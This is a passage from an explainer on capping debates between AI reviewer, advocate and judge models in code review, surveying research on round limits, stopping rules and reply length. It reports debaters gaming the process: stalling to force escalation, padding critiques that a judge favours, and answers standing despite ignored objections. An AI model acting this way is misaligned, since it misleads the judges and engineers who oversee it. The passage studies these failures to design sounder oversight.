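In the original example, the break-even point rises from $157 to $470 if the transcript makes the engineer 5 points more accurate on the unresolved cases, and falls to $94 if it makes the engineer 5 points less accurate.

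Until someone measures this effect in code review, it seems safest to send the engineer the evidence without trying to persuade them. For the averaging function, that means sending the unguarded call, the query that selects customers, and the question of whether that query can return a customer with no orders.

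## How should the exchange be capped?

The two models have to stop arguing about averaging before the dispute can reach the engineer. A *cap* is a limit fixed in advance on rounds, words or cost, with a rule for what happens when the exchange reaches it. It has to specify how many replies each side gets, how long they may be, and what a side must offer to earn another round. It also has to specify what the system does if the two still disagree, which is easy to overlook but can decide which side wins.

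### What happens at the limit

If the reviewer's finding stands by default when the rounds run out, the reviewer has no reason to concede. Even if the advocate quotes a query showing that the export job loads only customers with orders, the reviewer can quibble about the query until the exchange ends. Dropping the finding by default would let the advocate stall in the same way.

If the judge decides the outcome, neither side can win just by stalling until the exchange ends, because the judge can hold an unanswered point against the side that avoided it. But the judge has to rule even when the evidence is inconclusive, and both sides benefit from filling their last turn with confident prose.

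Escalating unresolved disputes to an engineer spares the judge from guessing, but it gives the losing side a reason to prolong the dispute. An advocate that expects to persuade the judge 20% of the time and the engineer 40% does better by keeping the dispute open. Each case it prolongs then needs the escalation that the second exchange was supposed to avoid.

These incentives matter most for models trained to win. A model that only follows a prompt isn't rewarded for the result, but it may still stall if its instructions forbid it to concede.

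### Two rounds or five?

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system with several independent reviewers that did well in the code experiments. A meta-reviewer reads the reviews and either accepts the author model's answer or sends it back. The cycle ends when the meta-reviewer accepts an answer or the system reaches its limit. The author model's latest answer then becomes final, so if the system reaches its limit after a rejection, the revised answer goes out without further review.

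The prompt also tells the author to insist on its first answer if it disagrees with the meta-reviewer. This is meant to stop the author from abandoning correct answers, but combined with the default, it lets the author's answer stand even if the author ignores every objection.

The MARS experiments allowed two rounds, counting the first answer as one. Wang and colleagues chose that number because they had limited computing resources and time, and they left longer exchanges to future work. On hard science questions with GPT-4o-mini, MARS used 7,903 tokens per question and an ordinary group debate used 17,083, at about the same accuracy. Both ran for the same number of rounds, so the cap doesn't explain the difference. MARS used fewer tokens because its reviewers didn't read one another's messages.

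In Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill allow five rounds between the reviewer and the critic "for cost control" and report no test of that number. Their general instructions for coding agents allow seven rounds, after which the agent escalates to the user. The version for GitHub issues allows five and doesn't name anyone to escalate to.

The two limits also count different things, since a round in MARS can end with a new answer, while a round in Adversarial Review's inner loop can change only the review. The limit in MARS is closer to the one on Adversarial Review's outer loop, which allows two passes over the plan and two over the code in the GitHub version.

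Fixed limits of two to five rounds are common, according to *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026). Experiments that vary the number mostly support the low end of that range. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), where models turn word problems into optimization programs, the first round of debate brought most of the improvement. Later rounds raised accuracy from 71% to 74% on one difficult set, but on an easier one the third round lowered it from 93.4% to 92.5%. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), a short fixed limit gave the best average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. The models in both experiments revise their answers together, so the results are only indirect evidence about advocates arguing before a judge.

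### Stopping when the verdicts settle

An adaptive limit ends the exchange when another round seems unlikely to change much. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, have seven copies of a model judge a case, read one another's judgments, and judge again for up to ten rounds. Their stopping method looks at a whole batch of cases:

1. After each round, it counts how many of the seven judges are right on each case.
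2. It fits a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to these counts. A Beta-Binomial describes counts of successes when the chance of success itself varies. With two of them, one can cover cases that most judges get right and the other can cover cases that most get wrong. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which distribution each case belongs to and adjusting the distributions.
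3. From the fit, it calculates $F_t(\psi)$, the estimated probability that the judges' rate of correct verdicts is at most $\psi$ after round $t$. It then finds the largest difference from the previous round:

$$D_t=\sup_{\psi}\left|F_t(\psi)-F_{t-1}(\psi)\right|.$$

4. It stops when $D_t$ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

For example, if the estimated probability that the rate is at most one half rises from 40% to 43%, and no other point on the curve moves by more, then $D_t$ is 0.03. The method requires a second small change because the first can be misleading. In one experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash, $D_t$ fell below the threshold by the third round, rose again, and did not settle until the sixth.

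The first step requires the correct answers, so a team can't use this method on a live code review, where nobody knows yet which judges are right. The team could instead run it on old cases with known outcomes and use the result as a fixed limit.

Across 22 combinations of model and task, the method stopped after two to eight rounds, with an average of about five. Accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than after ten rounds. But ten rounds is a lenient baseline, and the method compares less favorably with a fixed three-round limit. The table shows accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

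| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Fixed 3 rounds | Adaptive limit | Rounds used by adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (sports) | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 6 |
| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 5 |
| MLLM-Judge (images) | 68.0% | 68.2% | 68.6% | 5 |
| JudgeAnything (images) | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 8 |

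The adaptive limit used one to five more rounds and gained at most 0.6 points, well within the margins of error. Hu and colleagues describe it as using fewer rounds, but by their own figures it used more in this comparison.

A stable verdict can also be wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B on the sports questions, a vote before any discussion was right 81.8% of the time, but accuracy was down to 73.7% when the discussion met the stability test after seven rounds. On JudgeBench, the seven judges tended to be either all correct or all incorrect about a case by the second round. This fits the martingale result, in which discussion can settle on an error as firmly as on the truth. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* proposes a stopping rule based on how closely the participants agree, and presents it as a way to control computation that doesn't improve an answer by itself.

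### Stopping on a budget

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) combines a stability test with a budget. Two advocates defend different answers, and a judge scores both and gives them feedback after every round. The debate stops when the gap between the scores is stable, when the transcript exceeds its token budget, or after five rounds. A jury of models with different assigned backgrounds then reads the transcript and votes, and the judge's scores break ties. Models therefore decide the outcome when a debate reaches its limit, however close the case is.

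In 1,200 debates analyzed by Harrasse and colleagues, 58% stopped by the second round, and the average was 2.71 rounds. Stopping early saved 40% of the tokens that five full rounds would have used. Forcing the debates to continue changed 6% of the verdicts, mostly in near-ties. The saving is easier to trust than the 92% accuracy reported for this analysis, because the main results for the same procedure range from 83.5% to 86.3%.

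They support the stopping rule with a convergence theorem. It treats the score gap after round $r$, written $\delta_r$, as uncertain and counts a round as a success if the gap grew. With $w_r$ successes so far and starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, the model is

$$\delta_r\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha_0+w_r,\ \beta_0+r-w_r).$$

The theorem states that if the expected gap converges to a true difference $\Delta>0$, then the probability that $\delta_r$ lies within any small distance $\varepsilon$ of $\Delta$ approaches 1. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average:

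$$P\big(|\delta_r-\mathbb{E}[\delta_r]|\ge \varepsilon/2\big)\le \frac{4\,\text{Var}(\delta_r)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/r$, so the gap ends up close to its expected value. But the argument depends on the assumption that this expected value ends up at the true difference. In this model, the expected value approaches the share of rounds in which the gap grew, which need not be related to which answer is better. A judge that increasingly favors the more fluent answer could produce the same pattern. One of the judge's prompts also includes an instruction to give feedback that will make future scores more divergent, which may explain some of the growth.

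The theorem also describes an endless debate, while most of these debates stopped by round two. If $\alpha_0=\beta_0=1$ and the gap grew in one of two rounds, the variance is 0.05. For $\varepsilon=0.25$, the inequality then gives an upper bound of 3.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The case for stopping early therefore rests on the 6% figure, not on the theorem.

### Stopping when the answer is likely to be right

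A system needs past cases with known answers to tell a correct verdict from one that has merely stopped changing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, use such cases to decide when to escalate. Three models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up past debates with similar group confidence in the top answer and a similar lead over the runner-up. It takes the share of those debates that had the right answer at that point, then subtracts one margin for differences between the cases and another for chance. If the result clears a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it runs another round or, after the fourth, passes the question to a person.

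On the tasks where the system acted, it handled up to 84% of questions without a person and was right on up to 96% of those. On the harder tasks, it escalated most questions. Its guarantee holds only if the first margin is large enough and the two confidence measures capture what matters about a debate.

Such a rule also needs a lot of data. With the paper's settings, the margin for chance is about 7.6 points when the system compares a case with 512 past debates and 15.3 points when it uses 128. Even if 97% of the 512 closest debates had the right answer, subtracting the margin would leave an accuracy estimate of at most about 89%. A team with a few dozen labeled disputes would do better with a fixed limit.

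A system needs a good way to reach the verdict, whichever stopping rule it uses. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to decide both when to stop and which answer to accept. Making both decisions, the model scored 72.0% on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions. It scored 62.0% when it chose the answer after a fixed three rounds, and 66.2% when it chose the stopping point and a majority vote decided the answer.

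### How long may a reply be?

Limiting the number of rounds does little if replies can be any length. Without a word limit, the advocate in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs dominated by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored. The researchers think debate training will usually lead to this kind of exploitation unless something restrains the players.

They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and replies, but not on the solver's first answer. The prompt stated the limit, and going over it reduced the reward in proportion to the excess. These limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the advocate became more aggressive, used bold text for emphasis, and occasionally dominated. The solver's accuracy stayed stable even at 150 words.

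A short limit can also exclude a good argument. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits can stop an advocate from explaining a subtle error in detail, even when that might help the judge. An advocate can write "The export job calls this function without a check" in under 50 words, but may need more to explain a bug that appears only when two jobs change the same list at once.

In code review, it makes sense to limit the length of the argument and set a separate limit on quoted code. Without the second limit, the padding will move into the quotations.

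### A worked rule

The following rule combines these findings, but no experiment has tested it as a whole. The 100-word limit comes from the training experiment, so a team should adjust it to fit its own cases.

1. The system records both sides' verdicts after the first exchange. If they agree, the judge rules, with occasional spot checks. If they disagree and the judge can run a check that would settle the dispute, it runs the check and rules.
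2. Otherwise, either side may request a second exchange by naming new checkable evidence and the result that would change the verdict. If neither side can, the case escalates.
3. Each side replies once, in at most 100 words plus a short quotation. The side that made the request goes first.
4. Replies may address only the disputed finding. Any new issue becomes a separate finding with its own first exchange.
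5. The judge tests the evidence. If that settles the question, the judge rules, even if one side still objects. If it doesn't, the case escalates.

The second step is based on Adversarial Review's typed disagreements, but it adds a way out of disputes that no code can settle. The fifth step makes stalling less rewarding, because a side can't force an escalation just by continuing to object.

In the averaging example, the advocate has quoted the guard on the order-history page, and the judge has only the changed lines. The reviewer requests a second exchange, quotes the unguarded call in the export job, and agrees to withdraw the finding if that job can't pass an empty list. The advocate replies with the query that selects customers for the job, and the judge opens the file to read the query.

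| What the judge finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| The query selects only customers with at least one order, and their orders go straight to the function | The judge dismisses the finding |
| The query selects all customers, including those with no orders | The judge upholds the finding |
| A later step removes canceled orders, and the code doesn't show whether any customer could be left with none | The case goes to the engineer with the call, the query and that question |

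The rule would fail if neither model raised the export job, because they would have nothing to dispute. Spot checks might catch a few of these errors, but a better cap wouldn't. The rule would also fail if the judge misread the evidence, like the judge that accepted a program despite being told about an input that made the program fail.

Some disputes need a third exchange. Suppose the query does exclude customers without orders, but engineers sometimes bypass it by rerunning the job by hand from a separate list. The reviewer has used its only reply and can't point this out, so the judge reads the query and dismisses a real bug. Letting a side ask for escalation when it has one more piece of evidence would fix this case, but it would also give a losing side a way to stall.

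A bug that takes 300 words to explain could lose for a similar reason. On a team whose disputes are mostly about design or priorities, almost every case would escalate at the second step, so the rule would save the engineer little work.
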